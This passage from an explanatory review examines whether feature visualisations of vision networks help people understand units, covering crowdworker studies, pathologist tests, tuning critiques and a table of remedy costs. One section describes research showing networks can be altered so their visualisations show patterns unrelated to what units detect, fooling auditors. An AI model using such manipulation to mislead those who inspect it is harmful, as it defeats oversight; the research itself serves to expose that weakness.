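Supporters of synthesised images also argue that an optimised image might isolate what causes a channel to activate. Dog eyes nearly always appear with dog faces, so photographs can't show which of the two a channel responds to. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this argument with 323 crowdworkers. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part hidden by a square in the average colour of the pixels underneath, and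 chose the copy that still activated the channel more.

| Guide | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Synthesised images | 67% |
| Photographs, mixtures or partly blurred photographs | 66–67% |
| No guide | 60% |
| Rule: choose the copy that hides less of the main object | 63% |

Synthesised images helped a little, but no more than photographs. A rule that ignores the network got more than a third of the benefit. The two researchers who designed the task scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowdworkers, so lack of effort doesn't explain the low scores. MACO did help in a similar task that Fel and colleagues used later, but that task covered named classes, not channels.

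The largest study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), used the same kind of task as the 2020 study and collected more than 130,000 responses covering 767 units in nine networks. Photographs were more helpful than synthesised images for every network. Adversarial training made a ResNet-50's synthesised images significantly more helpful, which fits the evidence that it makes gradients more recognisable, but photographs were still far more helpful.

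The test photographs in that experiment were the most extreme in ImageNet. When the researchers used slightly less extreme ones for two of the networks, accuracy with synthesised images fell almost to chance. The visualisation method's settings may partly explain the poor results, since researchers had developed the method mainly on GoogLeNet. The 2023 team adjusted the number of steps and the variety of images for each unit, but kept most of the other settings.

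Even these modest scores may be inflated. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the photograph version of the task but replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People should have been guessing, but they were right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, apparently because they could use the weakly activating examples to rule out the wrong answer.

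In their own study, 377 people saw a MACO image, nine photographs and the matching heat maps for a feature, and then either clicked where it would be active in a new photograph or described it in words. Participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, although they clicked least accurately and their descriptions agreed least for that model. A convincing picture can evidently make people overconfident. Participants saw all three kinds of explanation together, so the study can't separate MACO's contribution from that of the photographs.

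Specialists also have trouble with these images. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) synthesised images in Fourier space for a network that recognises nine types of tissue on microscope slides. They then asked four pathologists to name the tissue. The pathologists' agreement fell from 0.75 for real slides to 0.31 for synthesised images, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Fat and lymphocytes remained recognisable, but the pathologists often disagreed about connective tissue and smooth muscle.

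The network classified real slides accurately, so the images generated from it either leave out some of the evidence it uses or show that evidence in a form that pathologists can't read. The suppression of fine detail may be one reason, but Gustav and colleagues didn't compare images made with different amounts of high-frequency suppression, so the size of its effect is unknown.

None of these tests would expose the agency's invisible mark. The photographs with the highest "horse" scores would all carry it, but participants would see only horses, and would still correctly predict the network's behaviour on any test photographs from the same agency. To catch the flaw, a study would have to include photographs of horses without the mark, or marked photographs of other things.

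### Can a clean visualisation mislead?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered networks so that visualisations of their units showed patterns unrelated to what those units detect in photographs. In one case, the alteration lowered GoogLeNet's ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. This is possible because synthesised images differ so much from photographs that a network can process them differently. An auditor who relies on visualisations therefore has to trust whoever supplied the network.

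Ordinary networks have a milder version of the problem. Geirhos and colleagues used the 2017 method to make images for GoogLeNet's classes, then compared the resulting activations with those from photographs. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The synthesised images scored near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, so an image made for "cat" was about as similar to photographs of aeroplanes as to photographs of cats. The scores rose only in the last third. Some difference in early layers would be harmless, because a drawing of a cat has different textures from a photograph, but the mismatch extends to layers thought to detect parts of objects.

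Perfect feature visualisation reveals the images that produce a unit's highest and lowest responses, and the values of those responses. If the values are 10 and 0, guessing 5 for every other image is never wrong by more than 5. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no way of interpreting the two extreme images can guarantee a smaller error, because another network could have the same extremes and respond differently everywhere else. The result holds even for some much simpler families of functions, including convex ones.

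This result is about what can be guaranteed in the worst case, though, and trained networks are not the worst case. The participants who got 82% right did learn something from the extremes. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses and other methods to confirm them.

### Tuning for appearance

An essay by Explainable Intelligent Systems, a research project on explainable AI, objects to how researchers arrive at these images. The program adjusts the pixels to excite a neuron, but researchers also adjust the program and keep changes that make the images easier to understand. Much of this tuning aims to remove high frequencies. The essay compares the tuning to trying different statistical analyses until one gives a significant result. If researchers select a method because its images look meaningful, those images can't be evidence that the network's features are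 meaningful.

This describes a good deal of the work fairly. Yosinski and colleagues, for example, picked four settings out of 300 by looking at the results. Recipes also have many parts to adjust. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025)

ran 2,000 steps on InceptionV3 with weight decay, a total-variation step every four iterations, shifts of up to 26 pixels and random clipping. However, *Human-aligned Deep Learning* also found that its images stayed broadly stable when the weight decay and regularisation changed, so at least those results didn't depend on one lucky setting.

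In the 2020 experiment, participants did more than 30 percentage points better with the tuned images than without any guide, which they would not have done if tuning had produced attractive pictures with no connection to the network. Borowski and colleagues also found no significant difference in accuracy between channels that researchers had picked for their clear visualisations and randomly chosen ones. These results are a better reply than the usual one, that some constraint is unavoidable because unconstrained images tell people nothing. That seems likely from looking at such images, but none of the human studies above included them.

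The images therefore contain real information about the network, but this only partly answers the objection. Tuning the settings favours the part of a unit's behaviour that people can recognise, and correct predictions on ordinary photographs don't rule out other behaviour. Researchers could reduce the problem by fixing all settings on one set of units and then testing people's predictions on another.

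### What each remedy costs

The table lists the drawbacks of the main remedies. "Outside influence" means anything in the explanation that comes from a source other than the network. The times come from different papers and machines, so they are only a rough guide.

| Remedy | Detail at risk | Outside influence | Settings to tune | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalties, blurring | Edges and fine texture | Preference for smooth images | Penalty weight or blur width | Little extra per step |
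| Random shifts, rotation, scaling | Patterns that work at only one position or angle | Slight | Range of each change | Little extra per step, but many steps |
| Fourier weights | Fine patterns, which develop late | Typical spectrum of photographs | Weights and number of steps | Little extra per step |
| MACO | Anything that needs an unusual spectrum | Exact average spectrum of photographs | Crop size and noise | 23 to 48 seconds per image |
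| Image generators, diffusion models | Anything the generator can't draw | Strong, from its training images | Strength of guidance | About 96 seconds per image for EnergyDPS |
| SmoothGrad | Rapid changes in the score | None | Noise level and number of copies | About 50 times a plain gradient |
| FORGrad | Everything above the cut-off | None in the map itself | Cut-off for each network and method | Almost none once the cut-off is set |
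| Coarse masks | Small objects | Choice of fill | Penalty weights, grid size and fill | A separate optimisation for each photograph |
| Smoother activation functions | Fine detail the network fails to learn | None | Sharpness of the bend | Retraining |
| Adversarial training | Faint patterns that help prediction | Choice of attack | Size of the permitted change | About four times ordinary training |
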